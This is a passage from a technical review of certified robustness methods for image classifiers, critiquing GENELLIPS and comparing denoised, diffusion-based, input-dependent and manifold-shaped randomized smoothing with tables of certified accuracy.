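| GENELLIPS | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |

DensePure is far ahead at both radii, and GENELLIPS falls between the two diffusion methods at radius 2.0. GENELLIPS leads the best of the non-diffusion methods by 0.7 points at each radius. The paper doesn't give the number of test images. If it was 500, as in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the margin of error would be about 4 points, and the lead would be too small to distinguish from chance.

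GENELLIPS takes 2.7 minutes, about 10 percent less than ordinary randomized smoothing, which takes 3.0 minutes. The diffusion methods take 9 and 13 times as long as GENELLIPS. Computing the closed-form latent radius requires only a few matrix products per class, so estimating the encoder's Lipschitz constant presumably takes nearly all of the 2.7 minutes and uses up most of the time that the closed form saves.

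The newest baseline is from 2023, which is old for a paper from May 2026. The comparison omits recent Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt and the tighter confidence intervals for smoothing that Delattre and colleagues published in 2025. The CIFAR-10 table also contains no diffusion method. Newer baselines might not change the ranking, because LipNeXt certifies far fewer images at similar radii than GENELLIPS claims to. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty.

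It is also unclear how much of the improvement over older methods comes from the Gaussian classifier. GENELLIPS starts from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and from an encoder already trained to resist attacks, so the encoder could account for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary linear classifier on the same features, using the same estimate of the Lipschitz constant. That comparison would isolate the benefit of the Gaussian structure.

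### Are the image radii certificates?

The theorem that transfers the radius to images assumes that the latent distribution is exactly a Gaussian mixture, but its proof never uses this assumption. The proof requires a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER doesn't provide, even at a confidence level of 99.9 percent.

CLEVER was also designed for a function that outputs a single number, the gap between two scores. An encoder with 128 outputs has a matrix of derivatives at each point, and its local stretch is the largest singular value of that matrix. The paper doesn't explain how CLEVER was adapted to this case.

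If the true constants were twice the estimates, every radius would be half as large. The 40.5 percent on CIFAR-10 would then apply at radius 0.5, where all the baselines are above 54 percent. On ImageNet, the figure at radius 1.0 would be 31.1 percent, below every method in the table. For ordinary networks, the gap between estimates and guaranteed bounds is usually much larger than a factor of two.

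The formula printed in the theorem could cause an error of about the same size. It reads

m / ( L·√(c² + κm) + c ),

so the Lipschitz constant L multiplies only the square root. It should multiply the whole denominator:

m / ( L·(√(c² + κm) + c) ).

With the numbers from the worked example and L = 10, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.264 instead of the correct 0.195. When κ is zero and L is large, it gives nearly twice the correct radius. The proof does multiply the whole denominator by L, but it also inserts a factor of λ, which would make the radius in the worked example negative. These look like typing errors, and it is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used.

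The size of a certified radius also depends on the scale of the images. CLIP takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and Chu and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to that size. If enlargement repeats each pixel, it multiplies every ℓ₂ distance by 7, so a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image is about 0.07 on the original. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmarks measure changes to the original image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues don't state which scale they use.

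The reported radii may be too large for the original scale. At a radius of 0.5, GENELLIPS reportedly certifies 78.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the RobustBench models' average accuracy under attacks of that size. This radius also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, so if the figure is right, robust accuracy against such changes is at least 78.2 percent. FARE-4 with class names kept 57.3 percent. The comparison isn't strict, because GENELLIPS has a trained classifier that is 12 points more accurate on unaltered images, and an attack on an enlarged image can change more pixels. Still, the certified figure is supposed to be the conservative one, so its 21-point lead needs an explanation.

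The most direct check would be to attack the image classifier within its claimed radii. Emmanouilidis and colleagues attacked ELLIPS on the two-dimensional data but report no attack on the image classifier. They list the restriction to ℓ₂ and the need to fine-tune the encoder as limitations, but not the estimated constant. In the earlier version, they do suggest training encoders with smaller local Lipschitz constants.

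An encoder with a built-in Lipschitz limit would make the certificates valid. We could put the same head on a 1-Lipschitz network and use the same formula, provided that the head's Lipschitz constant is also bounded. This model would probably be less accurate than CLIP, but we could compare it with LipNeXt to see whether the Gaussian classifier gives larger certificates than an ordinary final layer.

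### What closeness to a Gaussian mixture guarantees

The paper's main theoretical claim is that the latent distribution only has to be approximately a Gaussian mixture. It measures the approximation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If P is the true latent distribution and Q the fitted mixture, then

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

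The proof starts by fixing the classifier, which also fixes the set of latent points it can certify. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that P and Q give to any set, including this one, differ by at most √(KL/2).

| KL divergence | Possible loss of certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 or more | 100 points, so no guarantee |

A KL divergence of 2 is easy to reach in 128 dimensions. For a Gaussian class with independent coordinates, an error of 0.18 standard deviations in each coordinate of the mean is enough. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality always leaves some guarantee, but at a KL divergence of 2 it still allows a loss of 93 percentage points.

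Emmanouilidis and colleagues report no value for the KL divergence, so the theorem gives no figure for either dataset. We can estimate the contribution from limited data alone. Even if each class were exactly Gaussian, fitting p parameters to n examples would produce a KL divergence of about p/(2n). A mean and an unrestricted covariance in 128 dimensions have 8,384 parameters. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives 0.84 and a possible loss of 65 points. ImageNet has about 1,200 per class, which gives 3.5 and no guarantee at all. Any real departure from Gaussian shape comes on top of this. (Strictly, there are only finitely many digital images, so P has no density and its KL divergence from a Gaussian mixture is infinite. Adding a little noise to the latent vectors would avoid that technicality.)

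The proof counts certified points whether or not their labels are correct, so the theorem also doesn't quite concern accuracy. Suppose two classes are mirror images of each other and all their labels are swapped. The distribution of latent vectors stays the same, so the KL divergence does too, but a classifier that was always right is now always wrong. Measuring the divergence on latent vectors and labels together would fix this. A point drawn from the fitted mixture also has no corresponding image, and therefore no local Lipschitz constant. The theorem makes sense for a latent radius, or for one constant shared by all images, but not for the image radii that the paper reports.

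We can still measure certified accuracy, because held-out images come from the true distribution. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 84.5 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 0.7 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about Gaussian shape and is far more precise than the KL bound could be. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why a good fit should help than as a certification method.

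### The normality test

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use Mardia's test instead of the KL divergence. The test checks whether a class's skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) match those of a Gaussian. All the classes in both datasets passed, with average scores of 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on ImageNet.

It is unclear what these scores are. If they were p-values, both would be below 0.05, which usually counts as evidence against a Gaussian. They can't be raw skewness values, because 5,000 points from an exact Gaussian in 128 dimensions would give a skewness of about 430. They might be standardized kurtosis scores, for which values near zero are consistent with a Gaussian.

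The perfect pass rate is itself odd, because at the customary 5 percent level about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes should fail by chance even if every class were exactly Gaussian. Emmanouilidis and colleagues may have used a more lenient threshold, or the test may have had little power to detect non-Gaussian classes. In either case, passing means that the test found no mismatch in two summary statistics. A distribution can match a Gaussian in both and still differ from it greatly, so the result does not bound the KL divergence.

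### How much data the fit needs

The remaining theorem compares the radius of the fitted classifier with the radius that the true means and covariances would give. It states that the two differ by at most about ε if the number of samples per class is of order

n = d^(1/4) / ε^(1/4),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This can't be right. For d = 128 and ε = 0.1 it gives about 6 samples, but a sample covariance in 128 dimensions isn't even invertible with fewer than 129.

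The proof shows that the error is of order (d/n)^(1/4). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = d / ε⁴,

or about 1.3 million samples per class in the same example. The mistake was to carry the exponent 1/4 over to n without inverting it. Even the corrected figure is optimistic, because one step of the proof bounds the error in log det Σ by d^(3/2)/√n and a later step replaces this with the smaller √(d/n). Keeping the larger term would give n of order d³/ε⁴. The earlier version of the paper had a different formula, d^(9/2)/ε^(9/2), and the appendix of the newer one still compares its experiments with that.

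These are worst-case rates with unknown constants, so the true error may be much smaller. The size of the error hardly matters for certification, because the formula gives a valid latent radius for the fitted classifier however inaccurate the fit is.

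## Can a generative model of the data enlarge certificates?

GENELLIPS cannot certify images until someone proves a bound on its encoder. Denoised smoothing also uses a model of the data but needs no such bound. Like ordinary randomized smoothing, it adds Gaussian noise to the image itself and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies. Before classifying each copy, however, it passes the copy through a denoiser, a network trained on real images to remove noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to certify an existing classifier without retraining it.

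### How a denoiser raises the radius

If we smooth the tilted rule, sign(x₁ + 10x₂), with σ = 0.5, only 57.9 percent of the votes at (1, 0) are correct, because noise in x₂ dominates the score. The certified radius is 0.0995. We can add a denoiser that moves each noisy copy to the nearer of the two data points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The tilted rule classifies both points correctly, so a vote is then wrong only if the noise moves the copy across the vertical axis. The share of correct votes rises to 97.7 percent and the radius to 0.5 × 2 = 1.

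The smoothing formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined. The certificate covers this combination, not the original classifier. It requires no assumptions about the data or how well the denoiser works.

Suppose a bad fit puts the denoiser's two points at (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) instead. The boundary moves to x₁ = 0.5. At (1, 0), the vote share drops to 84.1 percent and the certified radius drops to 0.5. The true distance to the new boundary is also 0.5, so the certificate is still correct. A worse denoiser could make the classifier mislabel (1, 0), but the certificate would still correctly guarantee that the label doesn't change within the certified radius.

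Inaccurate Gaussian densities in ELLIPS also leave the certificate valid, because they only determine the classifier. An error in GENELLIPS's encoder constant can make the certificate false, because the proof uses that constant.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues certified 4 percent of images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 when they smoothed an ordinary classifier without a denoiser, and 33 percent when they added one. They still certified 31 percent when they trained the denoiser with substitute networks instead of the protected classifier, so the method also works for commercial services that keep their networks secret. Training the classifier itself on noisy images worked better than adding a denoiser, certifying 52 percent.

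### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do this from images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, with a different α for each step. Smoothing uses x + σ·noise. Multiplying this by √α gives the right form at the step where

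σ² = (1 − α)/α.

Image generation takes hundreds of denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues run only one and use its estimate of the clean image. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, they certified 71.1 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. They used an existing denoiser and classifier without further training.

Training a denoiser on many noise levels makes it better at each one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier recognized 72.3 percent of images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1 percent of images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

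Some of the improvement comes from outside data, because the ImageNet classifier was also trained on a much larger image collection. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues compared a vision transformer pretrained on outside images with a Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network) trained only on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10 in both cases. Fine-tuning here means training the classifier further on denoised images. The first row gives the best earlier result at each radius among methods that used neither a denoiser nor outside data.

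| Classifier | Outside data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a denoiser | no | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Transformer | yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet provides the fairest test of whether a model of the data helps, because it uses no more data than the earlier methods. It does 3 to 6 points better than the best earlier method at the two smaller radii and about 3 points worse at the two larger radii.

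### When the denoiser restores the wrong class

Large radii require a lot of noise, which can erase the details that identify an image's class. In the ImageNet experiments of Carlini and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8 percent at σ = 0.25 to 60.0 percent at σ = 1. A denoiser replaces what the noise has destroyed with details typical of its training images, so it may turn a noisy picture of one thing into a clean picture of another. Running all the diffusion steps tends to make this worse, because it produces sharp images that often show something different from the original, while a single step produces blurry but mostly faithful ones.

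Even a perfect denoiser can return an image of the wrong class. Suppose that, among all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one, 70 percent show cats and 30 percent show dogs. A denoiser that picks one of these images at random returns a cat 70 percent of the time. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) shows that the chance of getting the original class back is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 58 percent. Always answering "cat" would be right 70 percent of the time, and no method can do better from the noisy image alone.

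Sampling many clean images and taking their most common class gives this better answer. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) run the diffusion model 40 times on each noisy copy with different random numbers, classify the 40 results and count the most common label as that copy's vote. They certified more ImageNet images than Carlini and colleagues did at every radius tested. Using more diffusion steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote over the 40 results, but raised it with that vote.

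Xiao and colleagues also use the density of the data, p, to explain why diffusion helps. If an attacker changes an image to a, an exact diffusion process returns a clean image x with probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp( −‖x − a‖² / (2σ²) ).

It therefore favours images that are both common and close to a. A denoiser that always returned the most probable image would return one of the correct class throughout a union of many convex pieces, one around each image of that class. This union may be much larger than the piece around the original image.

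In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, making the first class three times as common as the second increases the first class's radius from 1 to 1.14 and reduces the second's to 0.86. A certificate based on this calculation would be wrong if the densities were wrong. Xiao and colleagues avoid this risk by using the theory only to motivate their method. They calculate the certified radii from the votes with the usual formula, so the certificates don't depend on p.

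### Reducing the cost

DensePure runs the denoiser 4 million times to certify one ImageNet image (10,000 noisy copies, 40 runs per copy and 10 steps per run). Lei, Berner and colleagues timed a lighter version with 250,000 denoiser passes at 52 minutes per image in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). At that rate, the full version would take more than ten hours, so the 36.5 minutes that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list for DensePure probably refers to a lighter version too.

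Fine-tuning may provide much of the same benefit with far less computation. On CIFAR-10, DensePure certifies 76.6, 64.6, 50.4 and 37.4 percent at the four radii in the table above. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet is within about 1 point of DensePure at every radius and uses one denoiser pass per copy instead of 400.

Two papers take opposite approaches to choosing denoised images for fine-tuning. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to leave out images that have lost their original class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading as possible. Both papers report better results than earlier denoised smoothing, so it isn't clear whether the hardest images help or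 hurt.

Lei and colleagues remove the separate denoiser. They first train an encoder on pairs of noisy copies of the same image, with the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar latent vectors and to keep the vectors of different images apart. Because training links each noise level to the next, the encoder learns to match even a very noisy image to the clean one without reconstructing pixels. They then add a classification layer and train the whole network on labeled noisy images.

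The resulting network classifies each noisy copy in one pass. Lei and colleagues still add the noise to the image, so the certificate needs no encoder constant. With 10,000 votes, the smaller version takes 6 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the one-step diffusion method on the same hardware. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) instead drops the separate classifier and uses the diffusion model itself to classify the noisy images.

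### The best results

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ₂ radii. The results from Lei and colleagues are for their larger network with 100,000 votes, while the other methods use 10,000 votes.

| Method | Denoiser passes per image | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion (Carlini and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
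| DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) | 4,000,000 | 500 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% |
| Single network (Lei and colleagues) | none | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Misleading noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Neither of the 2025 methods clearly beats DensePure, from 2022. Hedayatnia and colleagues come close with 400 times fewer denoiser passes, but they used only 100 test images, so the margin of error is about 10 points. On CIFAR-10 they tested 500 images and certified 46.6 percent at a radius of 1, well above the 39.8 percent of the best earlier method without a denoiser. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 42.8 percent in their own run, so the misleading noise added about 4 points. It is unclear why that run beat the 36.4 percent of Carlini and colleagues.

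Lei and colleagues report that their network outperforms one-step diffusion at every radius, but they ran one-step diffusion with a smaller classifier, which certified only 41.4 percent at a radius of 1. Their network does worse than the original figures of Carlini and colleagues at radii of 0.5 and 1, and slightly better at 1.5 and 2. The result is still impressive because the network was trained only on ImageNet and is about a fifth of the size of the two networks that Carlini and colleagues used. It also exceeds the figure claimed for GENELLIPS at a radius of 1, and its certificates are valid.

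Network size also matters. The smaller version of Lei and colleagues' network, with about half as many parameters, certifies 45.6 percent of images at a radius of 1, compared with 51.2 percent for the larger one. The smaller version is only about a point above the best ensemble of earlier smoothed networks. But on CIFAR-10, a network of the same size that used a standard pretraining method and added noise did much worse than Lei and colleagues' network, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

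Outside data makes these comparisons harder. Xiao and colleagues found that DensePure certified 72 percent at a radius of 0.25 with a classifier trained on ImageNet alone, compared with 78 percent with the classifier pretrained on a larger collection. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses no training data from the task and reports better results than earlier methods that use the full training set. But it relies on CLIP and a text-to-image generator, both pretrained on outside data, so the comparison mostly measures the value of pretraining.

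### Sampling and the choice of noise level

Certification requires thousands of votes even with a better denoiser. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1 with 99.9 percent confidence, at most 3 of 10,000 votes can go to other classes, compared with about 100 of 100,000, which is about three times the error rate. This may partly explain why Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1 percent of ImageNet images at that radius, while an earlier ensemble certified 21.2 percent with 100,000 votes.

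Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses. Reducing that chance requires either taking more votes or certifying a smaller radius with the same number of votes.

The published figures also overstate what a single classifier can do, because researchers usually report the result from the best σ at each radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let σ depend on the image. The usual proof requires σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so they use a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice too. If the class is certified up to a radius of 0.8 and the choice of σ up to 0.5, the overall certified radius is 0.5. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

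The method adds about 60 percent to the certification time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its fine-tuned system certifies 48.0 percent at a radius of 1 and 17.0 percent at a radius of 2. One-step diffusion with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 52.4 percent at a radius of 1 but nothing at 2, and with σ fixed at 1 it certifies 37.4 and 24.0 percent. So the method gives one classifier that works at both radii, but a fixed σ chosen for either radius does better at that radius.

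*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the certification procedure itself. It treats denoising as a long series of noisy measurements of the input, each of which can depend on earlier results. It certifies the entire process using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much an input can affect a random output. The paper reports higher ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

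*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. The certificates are valid only if the method fully accounts for the error in that approximation.

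## What is gained and lost by certifying only changes the data support?

Denoised smoothing certifies a ball, so its guarantee must hold for changes in every direction, including many that never occur in real data. Other methods certify a region that is long in some directions and short in others. This can cover much larger changes of the expected kinds, but an attacker can exploit the directions in which the region is short.

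### Noise that differs by direction

Randomized smoothing works with any Gaussian noise, provided that every input gets the same noise. If the noise has covariance Σ and the top class has vote share p, the certificate covers every change δ with

√( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is an ellipsoid. Its semi-axis (the distance from the centre to the surface) along each principal direction is Φ⁻¹(p) times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. To prove this, we measure each direction in units of its own standard deviation, which makes the noise equal in all directions, so the usual theorem applies.

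For the tilted rule, sign(x₁ + 10x₂), at (1, 0), noise with standard deviation 1 along x₁ and 0.1 along x₂ gives the correct class 76 percent of the votes. This certifies an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.707 along x₁ and 0.0707 along x₂. Ordinary smoothing certifies a disc of radius 0.0995 for the same rule. The ellipse reaches about seven times as far along x₁, but the largest disc inside it has a radius of only 0.0707.

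### Noise chosen for each image

An image far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise than one near it. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore search for the noise level σ that gives each image the largest radius. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, choose a separate noise level for every pixel value of every image. They maximize the volume of the ellipsoid while trying to keep the best ball from the simpler method inside it.

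The table shows their certified accuracy for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. For ANCER, the radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

| Data and ℓ₂ radius | Same noise for all images | One level per image | One level per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 42% |

These gains are large and take little extra time. Certifying an ImageNet image took 147 seconds with ANCER, compared with 110 seconds using the same noise for all images.

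The ellipsoids are fairly round. On ImageNet, the largest ball inside the ellipsoid has an average radius of 1.81, and a ball with the ellipsoid's volume would have an average radius of 1.98. Both methods look for noise that suits the classifier and don't model the data. ANCER can stretch its ellipsoid only along individual pixel values, not along directions in which pixel values vary together.

### Why the usual proof then fails

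The usual proof compares votes at two points under the same noise. If the noise depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise.

Suppose a base classifier on a line answers B between −0.2 and 0.2 and A everywhere else. The method uses σ = 1 at 0.5, where A gets 86 percent of the votes and the usual formula gives a radius of 1.08. It uses σ = 0.1 at 0, where B gets 95 percent of the votes. So the prediction changes within a distance of 0.5, well inside the claimed radius.

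In high dimensions, even a tiny difference in σ can change the prediction. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise nearly always has a length close to 27.7. Suppose the base classifier errs only on noisy copies closer than 26.9 to the image. These make up 1 percent of the copies, so the correct class gets 99 percent of the vote. If σ drops by 4 percent to 0.48 while the image barely changes, about 80 percent of the copies fall inside that distance and the prediction changes.

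*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) works out the general case. When σ differs between two points, the worst-case errors fill either a ball or everything outside one, whereas with constant σ they fill a half-space. At a vote share of 99 percent, the certificate for one CIFAR-10 image cannot extend to a second image whose σ is less than 96.1 percent of the first's. For ImageNet the limit is 99.5 percent. Meeting these limits does not guarantee a certificate, and certifying a useful distance requires the two σ values to be even closer.

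They also prove that for a given vote share and a given σ at the image, varying σ elsewhere can never increase the certified radius. Any benefit must come from giving each image a more suitable σ, but σ can hardly vary in high dimensions.

This complicates fitting the noise to the data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an argument by Anderson and Sojoudi that noise suited to the data distribution must depend on the input and have a non-zero mean.

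### Three repairs

One repair is to let σ vary, but only slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require

| log σ(x) − log σ(x′) | ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖,

which limits how different the noise can be anywhere in a ball around x. They then certify the largest ball that survives the worst σ allowed at each distance. In their experiments, σ grows with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, on the theory that isolated images tend to be far from the boundary. With r = 0.01, an image whose neighbours are 10 away gets only about 5 percent more noise than one whose neighbours are 5 away.

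This rule did better than constant noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because certified accuracy no longer dropped to zero so abruptly at the sampling ceiling. It was generally worse at σ = 0.5, and numerical problems prevented tests on ImageNet. The gains were clearer on a toy dataset designed to suit the rule, so a better rule for images might still help.

A second repair is to keep the noise constant within each certified region. Alfarra and colleagues do this by storing the regions already certified in a memory, and Eiras and colleagues adapt the method to ellipsoids. Wang and colleagues similarly divide the input space into regions. The predictions then depend on the order in which images arrive. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a secure building, which could never be restarted without erasing the regions that protect its earlier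 predictions. Eiras and colleagues saw few overlapping regions in their tests, and they count any overlap as a failure to answer when comparing with methods that use no memory.

The order in which the system processes images matters even when their regions don't overlap. An attacker normally sends the altered image instead of the original. If the system has never seen the original, its memory contains no region around that image, and it chooses new noise for the altered one. Certified accuracy measured by processing clean images first is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy under such an attack. The memory protects predictions for clean images that the system has already processed, which fits the offline uses that Eiras and colleagues recommend.

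The third fix is to certify the choice of noise as well as the class, as Sun and colleagues do with a second smoothed network. This gives an ordinary guarantee for a fixed classifier and doesn't depend on the order of the images.

### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take the shape of the noise from the data. They want to certify changes like those between real images, such as a lesion on an X-ray being slightly larger or smaller. The method has five steps:

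1. Find the 500 training images closest to the input x in ℓ₂ distance.
2. Compute their covariance and its principal components. This gives directions u₁, u₂, … and the variance λⱼ along each.
3. Add noise to x along these directions only, with standard deviation σ·√λⱼ along uⱼ.
4. Classify the noisy copies, take a vote and compute the usual radius, r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).
5. Convert r into an ellipsoid around x with semi-axis r·√λⱼ along uⱼ.

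The radius r applies in whitened coordinates, which divide the component along each direction by its standard deviation √λⱼ. Suppose the neighbours have variance 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and r is 0.75. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so the semi-axes in the original coordinates are 1.5 and 0.075.

Niazi and colleagues compared this with ordinary smoothing on several tasks. CelebA and CelebA-HQ contain photographs of celebrities' faces, which the classifier labels as smiling or not. The segmentation task assigns each pixel to a part of the face. For ImageNet, they added the noise to a vector of concept scores computed from the image. For retrieval, they added it to CLIP's image features and matched each photograph to a caption from a set that included misleading ones. The table gives results at σ = 0.5.

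| Task | No noise | Ordinary noise | Noise shaped by neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, CelebA | 92.0% | 45.0% | 92.0% |
| Smiles, CelebA-HQ | 94.3% | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Face segmentation, per pixel | 95.3% | 26.9% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet from concept scores | 78.6% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| Caption retrieval | 41.3% | 0.02% | 35.1% |

The retrieval figures are ordinary accuracy after smoothing, not certified accuracy. In the classification rows, an image counts as certified if its radius is above zero. The segmentation row uses a fixed whitened radius of 0.337. The concept-score certificates cover changes to the scores, not to the pixels.

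### Equal σ is not equal noise

The 45 percent figure for ordinary smoothing comes from a classifier whose prediction no longer depends on the image. It certified all 100 CelebA test images at an average radius of 0.75, the largest radius that 100 votes can certify at this σ, but classified only 45 correctly. The per-class results show that it increasingly certified "No-Smile" and lost its certificates for "Smile".

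This collapse is not surprising, because Niazi and colleagues never trained the classifiers on noisy images. They wanted to isolate the effect of the noise's shape, but ordinary smoothing depends on such training or on a denoiser. A smile classifier trained on noisy faces would be a much stronger baseline.

The two kinds of noise also differ greatly in length. A CelebA image here has 150,528 coordinates, so ordinary noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the noise shaped by neighbours has a typical length of 30. To test how much this matters, Niazi and colleagues added two baselines whose noise has the same typical length as their own. One spreads the noise equally over all coordinates, and the other equally over the directions found from the neighbours.

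| σ | Ordinary | Same length, all directions | Same length, neighbours' directions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.5, reducing the noise accounted for 35 of the 46 points between ordinary smoothing and the full method. Confining the noise to the neighbours' directions added 9, and scaling it by the variances added 2. At σ = 1, the choice of directions added the most, 35 points. Scaling by the variances never added more than 5 points, although the full method was ahead at every σ from 0.4 upwards.

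The 80 percent at σ = 0.5 corresponds to ordinary smoothing with noise of only 0.078 per coordinate. Ordinary smoothing at that noise level certifies a radius of at most about 0.12, but it does so in every direction.

The sample sizes matter less. With 100 test images, the margin of error on 92 percent is about 5 points. That is too large to resolve the differences due to scaling, but far smaller than the main gap. The gap also persisted in tests with up to 1,000 images and up to 1,000 noisy copies per image. However, using only 100 votes lowers the maximum whitened radius.

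### How much the ellipsoid covers

The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of the 150,528 directions and has no thickness in the others, so its volume is zero. An attacker can move an image outside it by slightly changing a single pixel value. Even rounding an image inside the ellipsoid to whole brightness steps would normally move it outside.

Pfrommer and colleagues also single out a few hundred directions, but their classifier discards all the others, so their certificate covers changes of any size in the discarded directions. Niazi and colleagues' classifier still responds to the directions outside its selected set, so their certificate doesn't cover any changes in them. Networks can be especially fragile in those directions.

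The ellipsoid is small even along the directions it covers. Whitening 500 images in a space with more than 499 dimensions puts every pair the same distance apart, √(2 × 499) or about 31.6, whatever the images show. The average certified radius on CelebA at σ = 0.5 is 0.68, so we can add only about 2 percent of the difference between any two of these faces before leaving the certified region. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this would rise to about 6 percent.

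The certificate covers a shift of 0.68 standard deviations along any single principal component, which could visibly change something like lighting. But the difference between two real faces combines hundreds of components.

Niazi and colleagues show noisy copies of faces in which the smile, eyes, skin tone or hair has changed while the face remains recognizable. These copies illustrate the noise, not the certified changes. In whitened coordinates, the noise is typically about 11 long, more than 16 times the certified radius. In ordinary smoothing, the noise is also much longer than the certified radius.

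A larger ellipsoid would not always be better. The method chooses neighbours by distance, regardless of their labels, so both smiling and unsmiling faces can shape the noise. Some directions may therefore turn a smile into a neutral expression, and a classifier that gave the same answer far along such a direction would be wrong.

The neighbours also determine which changes the method leaves out. Niazi and colleagues removed all faces with a certain attribute, such as eyeglasses, from the training data and tested the method on faces that had it. The method still certified many images, but accuracy fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and faces without beards. A change missing from the neighbours, such as putting on glasses, generally lies outside the certified directions.

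They also prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the data become denser. The relative error is roughly

√(m/k) + ρ/τ,

where m is the number of directions in which the data vary, k is the number of neighbours, ρ is the distance to the farthest neighbour and τ measures how gently the data surface curves. This is informative only if k is much larger than m. The main experiments keep as many directions as neighbours, and for data that really varied in 500 directions the first term would be about 1, an error as large as the quantity being estimated. This affects how well the ellipsoid represents the data, but the vote and the radius don't depend on it.

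### The guarantee keeps the noise of the original image

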